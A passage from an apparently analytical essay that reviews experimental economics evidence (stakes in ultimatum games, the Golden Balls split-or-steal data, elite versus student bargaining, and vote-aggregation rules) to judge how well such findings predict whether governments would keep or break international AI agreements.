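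In their meta-analysis, Larney and colleagues find that stakes have no effect on ultimatum offers, while Andersen and colleagues find that offers in India fall as stakes rise. The two studies cover different ranges of stakes, with a median top stake of $100 in the meta-analysis's ultimatum games, and the instructions in India pushed proposers towards low offers. In the meta-analysis, the Indian effect on offers is 0.27, and its confidence interval includes zero. In an older meta-analysis of 75 ultimatum experiments, Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that offers fall as stakes rise, and that rejections do too. Larney and colleagues didn't study rejections, so there is no such conflict over them.

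Stakes can affect both players even when offers stay steady, because the effects can cancel out. When the sum is larger, the proposer loses more if the responder rejects, which is a reason to offer more. But the responder is also less likely to reject, which is a reason to offer less.

Rejection rates in the ultimatum game are relevant to only one kind of defection, refusing an agreement because its terms are unfair. If the effect of higher stakes carries over to states, a government that gains a great deal from even a lopsided AI agreement is less likely to refuse it out of resentment than the usual laboratory results suggest. The game can't test whether the government would keep the agreement, because a responder who accepts an offer has no later chance to cheat.

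### Stealing the jackpot

The final round of *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009, comes closer to a decision about cheating. Two finalists each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the jackpot. If only one steals, that player takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They can talk before choosing, and about half explicitly promise to split.

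*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) covers 574 game show finalists, all of whom played for real money. Jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150 and averaged £13,416, when median UK earnings were about £400 a week. Jackpot size depended mainly on a random draw, whereas in some similar shows contestants build up the jackpot by answering questions, so those playing for large sums may differ from those playing for small ones.

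Overall, 52.8 percent of finalists split. The rate was 73.4 percent for jackpots up to £500, then dropped to about 45 percent for larger jackpots and stayed there. Above £1,500, there was no statistically significant relationship between jackpot size and the split rate.

This pattern fits poorly with a simple theory in which larger sums gradually override people's morals. Between £1,500 and £100,000, the jackpot rises from a month's pay to nearly five years' pay, yet finalists seem to have been about as willing to split at the top of that range as at the bottom. The drop in splitting at the start also fits poorly with the view that stakes don't matter.

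Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that finalists judged the jackpot against the other sums on the show. Several hundred pounds is a lot by laboratory standards, but here it was "big peanuts", and finalists may have felt that they might as well look good on television. To test this, the researchers used the largest jackpot that had been possible for each pair before the random draw. In the earliest episodes, doubling that figure raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points when the actual jackpot was the same. The effect faded as later contestants learned from watching the show what counted as a large sum.

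Similarly, in a negotiation over AI, officials who have spent a month discussing trillions might see a concession worth billions as minor. If so, its absolute value would be a poor predictor of how hard they will fight for it.

The 45 percent reflects more than goodwill. A finalist who expects the other to steal gets nothing either way, so she loses no money by splitting and looks generous. A state that restrains itself while its rival races ends up worse off than if it had raced too, which is a reason to expect less cooperation between states than on the show.

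Other evidence suggests that people still act on ideas of fairness when the sums are large. *Standing United or Falling Divided?* (van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) studied a game show in which three contestants had to agree on who would get which of three unequal shares of a large jackpot. Those who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares, were less likely to give way, and took home more. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe data that Goldreich and Pomorski collected from 1,246 online poker tournaments, in which the last few players could agree to divide the prize money and stop. The average prize pool was about $80,000. Pool size had only a small effect on whether players proposed or reached a deal, and no detectable effect when the pool was under $100,000.

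The audience may partly explain why nearly half of the finalists with large jackpots still split, while unfairness stopped mattering to most villagers. The choices also differ, because a villager who rejects an offer destroys money that both players would have had, whereas a finalist who splits gives the other a chance of a share. People may give up spite sooner than kindness when it costs them more money. If so, higher stakes between states would reduce angry refusals more than they would increase betrayals, but a comparison of one set of Indian villages with one British game show is weak evidence for this.

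### What larger sums cannot test

Even a billion-dollar experiment wouldn't answer most of the objection about stakes, because a dangerous technology doesn't multiply every payoff by the same number. Suppose that if both sides race, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs each of them L. Mutual racing is then worth 1 − pL instead of 1. Once pL exceeds 1, a state whose rival races does better to restrain alone, which is worth 0, than to race too, and the game becomes Chicken. Multiplying the original payoffs by a positive k can't produce this change, because it keeps them in the same order. Experimenters can create the new payoffs with money, and some have run games with a catastrophic threshold, but they are then testing a different game, which requires estimates of p and L.

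Experiments also rarely leave participants poorer. The villager who rejected her share of 20,000 rupees only gave up a windfall. A government that loses a war, or control over its own territory, loses things it already had and may not get a chance to recover. Karagözoğlu and Urhan mention the argument, based on Kahneman and Tversky's work, that people weigh potential losses more heavily than potential gains. This could make leaders more careful to avoid a disaster, but it could equally make them more willing to race if they fear losing their present position.

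The most important difference is who bears the losses. In a money game, the player who decides also gains, so raising the stakes raises his temptation. In a decision about AI, most of those killed or conquered would be people who had no part in making it.

Suppose a leader gains 2 from defecting, in popularity or a place in history, while defection does harm H to other people, and she gives each unit of that harm a weight of w relative to a unit of her own gain. She defects if 2 is greater than wH. If w is 0.01, she defects when H is 100 and cooperates when H is 1,000, because the harm to others has risen tenfold while her own gain stays the same. An experimenter who multiplied all the money by ten would raise both sides of the comparison and see no change. A leader with w equal to zero would defect however many people it harmed. Cash experiments in which players decide only for themselves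 can't measure w when the harm is loss of life.

Researchers can ask people to imagine such losses, but the evidence on imaginary stakes is mixed even for money. In an Indonesian experiment by Lisa Cameron, described by Karagözoğlu and Urhan, proposers made about the same offers for real and hypothetical sums. Responders, however, seemed less willing to accept a low offer when the money was hypothetical and they gave up nothing by rejecting it. If people respond to imaginary wars in the same way, players in a simulated AI crisis will refuse bad terms more often than they would with real lives at risk.

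### What a payoff table leaves out

The second objection is that the games are too abstract. A game presented as a bare table of payoffs fixes things that real negotiators can dispute, including the payoffs themselves. Both players can see what each outcome is worth to the other, whereas the United States and China may disagree about whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and neither can be sure what the other believes.

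Hiding only one number from the players can change their behavior a great deal. Straub and Murnighan asked 45 people for the lowest ultimatum offer they would accept. When they knew how much the proposer was dividing, 11 would take one cent. When they didn't know, 29 would. Someone who can't see the size of the pie can't tell whether an offer is unfair, so the fairness that experimenters find with a known pie may not appear in talks over benefits that nobody can measure. (It is also possible that each side would imagine a large pie and feel cheated by any offer, which a single anonymous offer gives people little opportunity to do.)

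Laboratory games also lack a history between the players. Before the final of *Golden Balls*, contestants vote one another off and lie about the value of the balls they hold. Finalists whose opponent had earlier voted against them were about 21 percentage points less likely to split. Only 28 people were in this position, but the effect was statistically significant. An opponent's earlier lies made no detectable difference. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants saw lying as defensive, like bluffing in poker, but saw a vote as an act against a particular person.

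The votes and lies were in the past, and neither changed what the finalists stood to win. They mattered because of what they meant to the people they were directed at. Similarly, a state that discovers a rival's secret data center could see it as ordinary hedging or as a betrayal, even though the payoff table is the same in both cases.

Players in these games also usually divide money that the experimenter has given them rather than money they have earned. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that ultimatum proposers who had won their role in a general knowledge quiz offered less than those who got it by chance, whether $10 or $100 was at stake. A country that has spent heavily to gain a lead in AI is more like the quiz winners, and may feel entitled to more than an even share of the benefits.

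Finally, anonymous players have no identity to live up to. *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, by Weber, Kopelman and Messick, organizes the research around a question that people ask themselves, often without noticing: "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" Abstract payoffs give players little help in judging what kind of person they are or what kind of situation they are in, so they have to draw on their own experience.

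### Naming the game

Experimenters can change how a game is described while keeping its payoffs the same. In *The effect of situational meaning on the behaviour of subjects in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Eiser and Bhavnani (1974) told some players that the game represented business dealings and others that it represented international negotiation. The second group cooperated more.

The experiment is good evidence that a description can change behavior, but it doesn't show that diplomats are more cooperative than executives. Players who hear that a game represents international negotiation act on their own idea of it, which may come more from speeches about peace than from the records of arms talks. Their choices are therefore almost no evidence of how much professional negotiators cooperate.

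In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) compared the effects of a game's name and its players' reputations. They had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game", as in Ross and Ward's earlier work, and asked people who knew the players to predict their choices. The name had a much larger effect than these people expected, but the players' reputations did not predict who cooperated and who defected.

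This is a useful warning to analysts who forecast from a leader's character, though governments have decades of previous dealings to go on and the players in this game had none.

A game's name may change what players want, or it may change what they expect of each other, since each knows the other has heard the same name. If both dislike betrayal enough to make the game a stag hunt, a name that raises q from 0.4 to 0.6 can lead both to cooperate instead of defect. Calling the talks "joint safety work" instead of "strategic competition" could therefore help two governments that are nearly ready to trust each other, but not two that would race whatever they expected the other to do.

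How a choice is described can also change what counts as doing nothing. In a taking game, the dictator decides how much of the other player's money to take instead of how much of his own to give. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators were more generous when deciding how much to take, although the final division can be the same in both games. This suggests that leaders negotiating an AI agreement may respond differently to "give up part of your lead" and "don't take away your rival's security", even if the limit on training is identical.

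### Does realistic detail help?

Some experiments about diplomacy closely resemble it, as the discussion above might suggest they all should. Druckman's *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility* used a simulated international conference on environmental regulation to study what influences bargainers' positions and tactics, which could not be studied with a table of four payoffs.

But realism does not always improve external validity. The most direct test is *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023), which varied three kinds of abstraction in survey experiments about politics: whether the situation was presented as hypothetical, whether the actors were real, invented or unnamed, and how much background was given. Presenting the situation as hypothetical made little difference to the results, and naming real actors mattered only in particular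 situations. Adding background detail weakened the effects being measured.

The last finding may arise because readers of a long text miss the part that matters. Suppose inspections raise support for an agreement by 20 percentage points among people who notice them. If everyone notices them in a short text but only 60 percent do in a long one, the measured effect drops from 20 points to 12. The longer text looks more like a real briefing, but 12 is not a better estimate for officials, because they would study the inspection clause closely.

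Young's football story, which turned the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, supports the same conclusion. So does List's study of market sellers, in which the bare game was the better predictor of the overall rate of cheating, but not of which sellers would cheat.

A detail's effect on the game matters more than how realistic it looks. Three paragraphs on an invented country's border disputes may only lengthen the text, but more actions and a chance to deceive give players new ways to defect. In *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, Schweitzer, DeChurch and Gibson (2005) had 111 pairs negotiate in an exercise that included a prisoner's dilemma with seven possible actions instead of two. They recorded the pairs' use of deception and of competitive but honest tactics.

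Naming real countries is the hardest case. If a scenario names China and the United States, participants bring in everything they believe about the two countries, including how trustworthy each is and how safe its laboratories are. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of inspections then loses control of several other causes. A forecaster who cares about these two countries may want those beliefs in the experiment, but only if participants hold roughly the same beliefs as officials. A student's view of the Chinese leadership differs from an American negotiator's, and differs even more from the leadership's view of itself. For a question about cheating, a game between two invented states that lets players hide violations and argue over the payoffs is probably closer to AI talks than a scenario with real countries and only two options.

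## Students, citizens and officials as players

Besides holding different views of the Chinese leadership, officials are older than students, many have bargained for a living, and they were chosen for their jobs. To find out how much an experiment's subject pool (the kind of people who take part) matters, researchers can give the same game to students and to elites, meaning people who have made or negotiated policy at a high level.

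Many scholars expected elites to play more selfishly than students. Studies of professional tennis players, footballers and traders had found that experienced people come closer to maximizing their own gains, either because they learn to or because those who don't drop out. If diplomats behaved the same way, a forecaster could ignore most of the fairness that students show in games and assume that governments will accept any AI agreement that leaves them better off than no agreement.

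### Elites in the ultimatum game

*The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) tested this expectation by comparing 102 American policy and business elites, who averaged 21 years' experience, with 132 college students. Of the elites, 67 came from government, including former members of the House of Representatives and officials from the State and Treasury departments. Another 27 were senior corporate strategists, and eight worked for think tanks or other non-governmental organizations.

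Each participant proposed a split of a $100 prize and, as a responder, stated the lowest offer he or she would accept. This minimum is the responder's demand, and any lower offer counted as rejected. Players were anonymous, but elites knew they were playing other elites, and students knew they were playing other students. At the end, the researchers drew one game at random and paid the two people in it.

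LeVeck and colleagues' *Supplementary Information Appendix* adds a third group, 1,007 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. It gives these averages:

| | Students | Online workers | Elites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer | $39 | $43 | $43 |
| Minimum demand | $25 | $27 | $31 |
| Patient choices, out of 20 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Players whose guesses looked random | 53% | 52% | 22% |

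Elites both offered and demanded significantly more than students, which is the opposite of what the studies of athletes and traders suggested. But the online workers offered as much as the elites did, so only the high demands set the elites apart from both other groups. (Four of the 102 elites never stated a demand.)

### Patience, reasoning and experience

The last two rows of the table come from tasks that measured traits in which elites might differ from students. In the patience task, participants chose 20 times between $100 in 30 days and a slightly larger sum in 60 days. In the reasoning task, they played six guessing games. Each player in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to some multiple of the group's average, such as two-thirds, wins. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50, so the best reply is 33. A player who expects the others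 to work this out picks 22. The researchers classified participants by how many such steps their guesses implied.

Both traits ought to lower demands. A patient responder has more reason to accept a prize that arrives later. A responder who thinks through the rules should notice that lowering her demand can never cost her money, because it turns some rejections into payments and doesn't change what she gets from offers she would have accepted anyway.

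LeVeck and colleagues found that each additional patient choice an individual made was associated with a demand about 55 cents lower among students and 60 cents lower among elites. Each further step of reasoning was associated with a demand about $5 lower in the two groups combined. The elites were more patient and reasoned further ahead, which would predict lower demands, yet they demanded about $6 more than the students. After the researchers adjusted for both traits, the gap grew to about $11.

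They attribute this to experience. Elites with more years in their field demanded more and also offered more. Learning has this effect in some evolutionary models of the game, where inexperienced proposers offer close to half because they don't know what responders will accept. Responders with high demands then do well, other players copy them, and the high demands persist. Selection could produce the same pattern if people who settle for little don't reach senior positions.

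Experience is hard to separate from age because the two were highly correlated (0.84) among the elites. When LeVeck and colleagues adjusted for age alone, elites demanded $13 less than students instead of $6 more. But the students were all about the same age, so this adjustment depends almost entirely on how steeply demands rose with age among the elites. The online workers provide a better test because their ages varied widely and few had made policy. Between the ages of 35 and 60, the fitted demand rises from about $23 to $36 among elites, but by only about $2 among online workers. Age alone is therefore not enough to explain the elites' demands, though the data can't show whether the explanation is learning or selection.

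A government's chief negotiator on AI will probably be near the experienced end of the range, so for a forecast it hardly matters whether her career made her demanding or she got the career because she already was.

A more serious doubt is that the stakes were small for these players. Of the 92 elites who reported their income, 62 earned at least $200,000 a year, and each had only a small chance that the researchers would draw one of his or her games, so rejecting $25 cost them practically nothing. The researchers found no link between income and demands after adjusting for age, but only seven of these elites earned less than $100,000, so the test could have missed a link. In the Indian villages, rejections fell to almost nothing when the stakes reached a large part of a year's income. A former Treasury official who would refuse $25 out of $100 may well accept the same share of something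 that matters to her country.

### Offers, demands and breakdown

The elites demanded more than the students but also offered more, so the averages alone don't show whether their bargains would fail more often. A responder who raises her demand from $25 to $31 makes a breakdown more likely, because she rejects offers of $25 to $30 that she would have accepted before. A proposer who raises his offer from $39 to $43 makes a breakdown less likely, because he satisfies some responders who would have rejected his earlier offer.

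The published standard errors imply that offers and demands had standard deviations of about $15 to $18. If both followed a bell curve, two students matched at random would fail to agree about 27 percent of the time, and two elites about 30 percent. The rates are close because the elites' higher offers would almost cancel out their higher demands. They are approximate because some players ask for exactly $50, which a bell curve doesn't account for.

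Offers and demands would match less well in mixed pairs. On the same assumptions, an elite responder would reject a student's offer about 37 percent of the time, while a student would reject an elite's offer about 20 percent of the time. These figures are estimates, because each group played only among itself. Proposers who knew whom they were facing would adjust their offers, but only as far as they could guess the other side's demand. American and Chinese negotiators have learned to bargain in different systems, and may resemble a mixed pair more than they resemble two former colleagues from Washington.

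The elites also played for themselves. A player who rejected an offer gave up her own chance of a prize, but when a diplomat rejects a treaty, a country bears the loss. Diplomats also usually act under instructions and seldom act alone. LeVeck and colleagues nevertheless suggest that demands for equal treatment help explain the deadlock over climate change. In their view, even a very unequal agreement would probably leave nearly all nations better off, yet poor countries have been willing to reject agreements they considered unfair.

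Self-interest could also explain those rejections, because a government that turns down this year's terms may get better ones next year. We can infer something about a player's motives from a rejected ultimatum offer because no second offer follows. If a state refuses the first draft of an AI agreement as unfair, a forecaster can't tell from the refusal alone whether its leaders resent the terms or are bargaining over them.

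### Politicians facing colleagues and citizens

Each group played only against its own members, so the elites may have demanded more because of who they were or because of whom they were playing. An experiment with sitting politicians helps to separate these explanations. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023) had 1,109 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States play ultimatum games. More than half were American local, county or state politicians, and the rest sat in national or regional parliaments. The politicians divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars, euros or francs, since paying legislators to play would be ethically questionable and in some places possibly illegal.

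The politicians offered 54 percent on average, compared with about 40 to 43 percent in meta-analyses of ordinary players in industrialized societies. Their demands averaged roughly 25 to 30 percent, similar to other people's. This seems to reverse the earlier result, in which the elites stood out for their demands but offered no more than the online workers.

The researchers told each player whether the other person was a citizen or a fellow politician. Politicians offered citizens 60 percent and colleagues 49 percent, and they demanded about 10 percentage points more from colleagues than from citizens. On average, they demanded 29 percent from colleagues in their own party and 34 percent from those in a rival party. LeVeck's elites demanded 31 percent from one another, which lies between these figures.

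That suggests a different reading of LeVeck's result. The difference of 10 points between politicians' demands of colleagues and of citizens is larger than the whole gap of $6 between elites and students. LeVeck's elites may have asked for more mainly because they were facing other elites. (This wouldn't explain why they also offered more than students did, since politicians offered their colleagues less than they offered citizens.)

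The high offers are less convincing than the demands as evidence of how politicians differ from other people. The politicians gave up no real money by offering more, and in four of the five countries they played during a face-to-face interview, which may have encouraged generosity. Sheffer and colleagues had no parallel sample of citizens, so they compared the politicians with published averages. Response rates ranged from 59 to 85 percent in the three Belgian parliaments but were under 4 percent at each level of American government.

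None of this affects the comparison between rivals and allies, because the researchers assigned the other player's party at random. Politicians offered a member or supporter of their own party 8.5 percentage points more than one from the other side, and demanded 7.5 points less. The same pattern appeared in all five countries. The gap was about twice as large towards citizens as towards colleagues. Sheffer and colleagues attribute this difference partly to legislatures, where politicians learn to work with their opponents.

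Among colleagues, the average offer exceeded the average demand by about 21 points when both belonged to the same party, but by only about 10 when they didn't, which leaves rivals a smaller margin for agreement. If officials treat a rival state as politicians treat a rival party, they will offer it less, demand more from it and reach fewer agreements. Two governments racing to build advanced AI don't share a legislature, so they may have even less of the experience of working together that seems to weaken the effect.

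### Comparing elites and the public across many experiments

Ultimatum games are only a small part of the evidence on elites. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World?* (2006), Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz presented military officers and students with the same foreign policy situation and concluded that the two groups made very different decisions. In a lobbying game by Helland, Monkerud and Løyning, experienced parliamentarians did worse than students. Analysts can use examples like these to support almost any view of elites, depending on which ones they remember.

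Joshua Kertzer, who also worked on the study of abstraction and detail in the previous section, compared elites with the public in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He systematically collected studies that had run the same randomized experiment on elites, such as politicians, civil servants or officers, and on the public or a convenience sample. He found 162 paired treatments in 26 studies. For each pair, he calculated how much the treatment changed each group's answers and tested whether the two effects differed.

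The difference in the size of treatment effects between elites and the public was statistically significant in 39 of the 162 cases. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 162 tests, so Kertzer applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After the correction, 19 differences, or about 12 percent, remained significant. Kertzer concluded that the effects didn't differ significantly in size in the other 88 percent of cases.

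This claim is about how people respond to a change in conditions, and findings of that kind should be the easiest to generalize. If it holds, researchers can study the effect of inspections or threats on students and online workers and expect officials to respond in roughly the same way.

However, a lack of significant differences doesn't show that the effects were equal. Suppose researchers ask 100 elites and 1,000 citizens a yes-or-no question and give half of each group the treatment. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is then as much as 10.5 percentage points. If the treatment moved citizens by 10 points and elites not at all, the researchers would detect the difference only about one time in six.

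### When a treatment moves nobody

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, raise the more basic objection that two groups can respond differently to a treatment only if at least one of them responds. If respondents skim a text or find it unpersuasive, the effect is near zero among both elites and the public, and the experiment appears to show that the two groups react alike.

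Guntermann and Lenz first removed 23 treatments they thought didn't belong in the comparison. Twelve came from a study of newspaper opinion articles and concerned issues that the articles hadn't discussed, so nobody had expected an effect. Others measured whether participants had noticed the treatment, or what they thought of experiments on officials. Guntermann and Lenz then combined similar treatments within each study, which left 90 effects. After the correction, 21 of these differed significantly between the groups, which is 23 percent instead of 12 percent. They regard this as broadly consistent with Kertzer's result.

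The picture changed when they looked only at treatments that had worked. Just 28 effects were significant among the public and 30 among elites.

| Effects included | Number | Significant differences after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, after exclusions and pooling | 90 | 23% |
| Significant among the public | 28 | 43% |
| Significant among elites | 30 | 63% |

When a treatment had no significant effect on either group, only 7 percent of the differences between elites and the public were significant, compared with 63 percent when it had a significant effect on both. Much of the apparent agreement between the two groups therefore comes from treatments that had no clear effect on either.

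These higher percentages are probably too high, because selecting significant results also selects overestimates produced by chance. If the treatment in the study with 100 elites truly moved both groups by 10 points, elites would show a significant effect only when chance pushed their estimate to nearly 20 points. About 15 percent of those cases would also show a significant difference from the public, compared with 5 percent of all cases. Selection can't easily account for a figure as high as 63 percent, but it makes that figure a poor estimate of how often elites really respond differently. Guntermann and Lenz also caution that there are too few working treatments for firm conclusions.

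Elites and the public can also differ significantly when the effect has the same direction in both groups, as when a warning about cheating lowers support for a treaty by 20 points among elites and by 5 among the public. The percentages don't distinguish such cases from reversals. Guntermann and Lenz describe one apparent reversal, from Rosenzweig's study of political violence. Citizens thought that voters would punish a candidate who supported violence, while politicians thought that supporting it might even help the candidate.

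Kertzer's collection supports only a fairly modest version of his claim. It gives no reason to assume that elites usually respond in the opposite way to the public, and it undermines any general rule that results from ordinary people are useless. It doesn't establish that elites respond as strongly as the public, because too few of the treatments had any effect. Most of the evidence also concerns how people answer questions rather than how they play games. Some of the best-known experiments on elites, for instance, measure how they judge another state's signals of resolve.

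Kertzer's second analysis compared the answers of foreign policy leaders and the American public to 1,504 matched questions, asked without any experimental treatment between 1975 and 2018. Depending on the year, the correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, or from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjusting for demographic characteristics. Part of the gap between leaders and the public therefore seems to reflect what kind of people become leaders. Guntermann and Lenz found a similar correlation, 0.87, between elites and ordinary people in the untreated groups of the experiments, without any adjustment.

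Officials' and the public's answers can correlate closely while their levels differ, as with students' donations inside and outside the laboratory. If officials were 15 points more willing than the public to use force in every scenario, the correlation would be perfect, but a forecast based on the public's answers would always be 15 points too low.

### Adjusting student results for officials

The minimum share that officials will accept looks only slightly higher than the minimum for students. Students demanded about 25 percent, LeVeck's elites 31, and politicians facing colleagues between 29 and 34. A forecaster who starts with the student figure might raise it by 5 or 10 points for an experienced negotiator facing another. That adjustment is much smaller than the uncertainty about stakes, given how far rejections fell in the Indian villages as the sum grew. To learn how often governments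 will refuse unequal terms, it would be more useful to test what happens when refusing means giving up a large sum than to recruit another hundred diplomats for a $100 game.

No similar adjustment is possible for cheating, because neither LeVeck's elites nor Sheffer's politicians had a chance to break an agreement. Experiments with officials have therefore not made students' defection rate in a prisoner's dilemma a better estimate of how often officials would defect.

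The direction of an effect seems more likely to hold across groups. More patient students, online workers and elites made lower demands, although the relationship fell just short of statistical significance when the small elite sample was analysed alone. Hostility towards a rival party lowered offers and raised demands among politicians in five countries. If nobody has tried a treatment on officials, it is reasonable to assume at first that it works in the same direction as among students, but with less confidence where officials know something relevant that students don't. For example, students may trust a rival more after reading that it has accepted inspections, but an official who has watched a country move equipment out of a building the day before inspectors arrived could respond to the same news by looking for a hidden site elsewhere.

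## From one player to a government

Even in the experiments on officials, each player decided alone. A government decides whether to refuse or break an AI agreement through meetings among people who disagree, some of whom can block the others. Political scientists use the term "aggregation problem" for the difficulty of inferring what a state will do from findings about individuals.

### Allison's objection

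The best-known source of the objection is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of how the Kennedy administration chose its response after the Soviet Union secretly began installing missiles in Cuba. Allison attacked explanations of such decisions that treat a government as one rational person. He wrote that the "maker" of policy is "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) summarizes the argument as a claim that it may be plausible to model an individual as rational, but nothing justifies applying the same model to a team.

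Allison proposed two alternatives. In his organizational process model, a government's behavior depends on the procedures and constraints of its organizations. If an AI agreement bans training runs above a certain size, but the agency that licenses data centers has never measured the size of runs, the state may violate the agreement without anyone choosing to. In his governmental politics model, policy comes from officials with their own preferences and biases. Scholars of bureaucratic politics often add that advisers' views on policy depend on the offices they hold, so a defense official would oppose limits on military AI largely because of her job.

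Either model makes trouble for the four-step forecast, because there may be no single set of payoffs to put in the table. Suppose three ministries rank three policies as follows, and the government adopts whatever two of them prefer:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign ministry | Sign and comply | Sign and evade | Refuse |
| Defense ministry | Sign and evade | Refuse | Sign and comply |
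| Justice ministry | Refuse | Sign and comply | Sign and evade |

Each ministry's ranking makes sense on its own. The foreign ministry wants a treaty that works, or at least one that is signed. The defense ministry wants the rival to hold back while its own programs continue. The justice ministry dislikes the treaty but thinks secret violations would be worse.

Complying beats evading by two votes to one, evading beats refusing, and refusing beats complying. The government's preferences therefore form a cycle, which a consistent individual's would not, so no list of payoffs can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. The government's policy depends on the order of the votes. If it first votes between refusing and complying, and then between the winner and evading, it evades. If it first votes between evading and refusing, it ends up complying.

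### Powell's dilemma and two replies

In *Research Bets and Behavioral IR*, the game theorist Robert Powell (2017) presents the aggregation problem as a challenge to anyone who uses behavioral research to explain international politics. He points out that the research is about individuals, while the actors in most theories of international relations are aggregates such as states, ministries and rebel factions. He sees two broad ways of closing this gap and objects to both.

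One way to get from individuals to a state is to give the state the psychology of a person, which Powell calls a quasi-behavioral approach. An analyst does this when she subtracts three points from a state's payoff for betraying a partner because people in laboratories dislike betrayal. Powell objects that such an assumption is only weakly linked to the findings that inspired it. The experimenters measured this dislike in people, not in states.

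The other approach is to make individuals the key actors. Experiments can then support the analyst's assumptions about each official, but she also needs a theory of how the officials' choices combine into a policy. According to Powell, international relations theory has long faced obstacles of this kind and mostly hasn't overcome them. Recruiting better subjects, such as a hundred ambassadors, would improve the description of the individuals but not the theory of how their choices combine.

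Gildea (2020), in *Psychology and aggregation in International Relations*, is more optimistic. He argues that scholars may have overstated the problem, and that preoccupation with it may hinder interdisciplinary work rather than prepare the way for it. Whether he is right depends on the finding a forecaster wants to use. She can apply an individual result to a cabinet without a theory of how cabinets work only if groups respond to the relevant condition just as individuals do.

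Davis (2023), in *Better than a bet*, replies that neither rational-choice nor behavioral assumptions are always right. The choice depends partly on the conditions under which the actors reason, which he calls macrofoundations, and partly on what the theory is for. He also defends "as-if" behavioral assumptions under certain conditions. A theorist could treat a state as if it disliked betrayal and work out what would follow, without claiming that the state feels anything.

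This avoids Powell's first objection, but if the theory doesn't claim that states have human feelings, experiments on humans no longer support it. A forecaster then has to judge it by how well it predicts what states do. Davis warns against using behavioral findings to patch a rational model after it has made a wrong prediction. This is tempting in forecasting AI diplomacy, because an analyst who predicted a race and then saw two governments restrain themselves could always add a dislike of betrayal to the model, and remove it if one of them cheated.

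### Biases that survive a meeting

Experimenters can test whether groups behave like individuals. Political scientists have run three large group experiments on "hawkish biases", tendencies in judgment that push people towards confrontation. These biases include reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it) and the intentionality bias (reading deliberate hostility into harm that may have been accidental). People are also more willing to gamble when trying to avoid a loss.

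Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Hierarchical groups did no better than groups of equals, and neither structure significantly reduced the biases. More diverse groups showed similar biases and were slightly more prone to disagreement. So there is little reason to expect a meeting of advisers to correct a leader who dismisses an inspection plan because Beijing or Washington proposed it. Findings like these seem to justify Gildea's optimism.

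Groups that form the same beliefs as individuals may still make different choices in strategic games. Suppose news of a suspicious data center makes a cabinet as suspicious of its rival as each member would be alone. That suspicion could make leaders in a stag hunt race, but leaders in a prisoner's dilemma would race anyway. The group experiments provide evidence about beliefs, but a cabinet's choice also depends on the payoffs and on how it makes decisions.

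In a game, the other side also reacts, which doesn't happen when a group misjudges a hypothetical proposal. For example, a rival that expects a divided government to reject any compromise may stop offering one.

Three-person groups offered less than individuals did in the two experiments reported in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, in line with other evidence that groups often compete more. The groups divided a sum three times as large, so each person had about as much at stake, and their members talked face to face before making an offer or deciding whether to accept one. Groups, like individuals, rarely rejected offers, which suggests that groups were also willing to accept less.

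A forecaster who starts with students' minimum demands and raises them to predict an experienced negotiator's may therefore have to lower them again for a delegation. It is hard to estimate by how much, because a group's acceptance of one offer doesn't show the lowest offer it would have accepted.

### Counting votes

The rule for combining opinions can matter more than the opinions. Suppose five officials decide whether to defect, and each independently favors defection with probability 0.4. Under majority rule, the government defects if three, four or five of them favor it:

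10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 0.32

If any one of the five can block cooperation, the government cooperates only when all five favor it, so the probability of defection is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. If all five must agree to defect, the probability is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01.

| Chance that each official favors defection | Majority decides | Any one can block cooperation | All five must agree to defect |
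| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Therefore, even if researchers knew exactly how often individual officials favor defection, the state might still defect nearly always or almost never.

Different kinds of defection often fall under different rules, even within one government, so a forecaster should ask who has to agree to each act. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block it if all 100 are present. If each senator independently opposed an AI treaty with probability 0.4, the Senate would block it about 91 percent of the time, even though most senators would usually favor it. Secretly evading a treaty in force may require several agencies to cooperate, in which case the right-hand column is the better guide. But if any one of five national laboratories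 could exceed the limit on its own, the middle column would again give the chance of a violation.

The calculation assumes that officials decide independently, which is unrealistic because officials in one government read the same intelligence and often belong to the same party. The decision rule matters less when officials think alike. If all five always agreed, the government would defect with probability 0.4 under any rule. Suppose instead that they all adopt the view in a shared briefing half the time and decide independently the other half. If the briefing also favors defection with probability 0.4, majority rule gives 0.36 and the blocking rule 0.66.

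### Bluffing by committee

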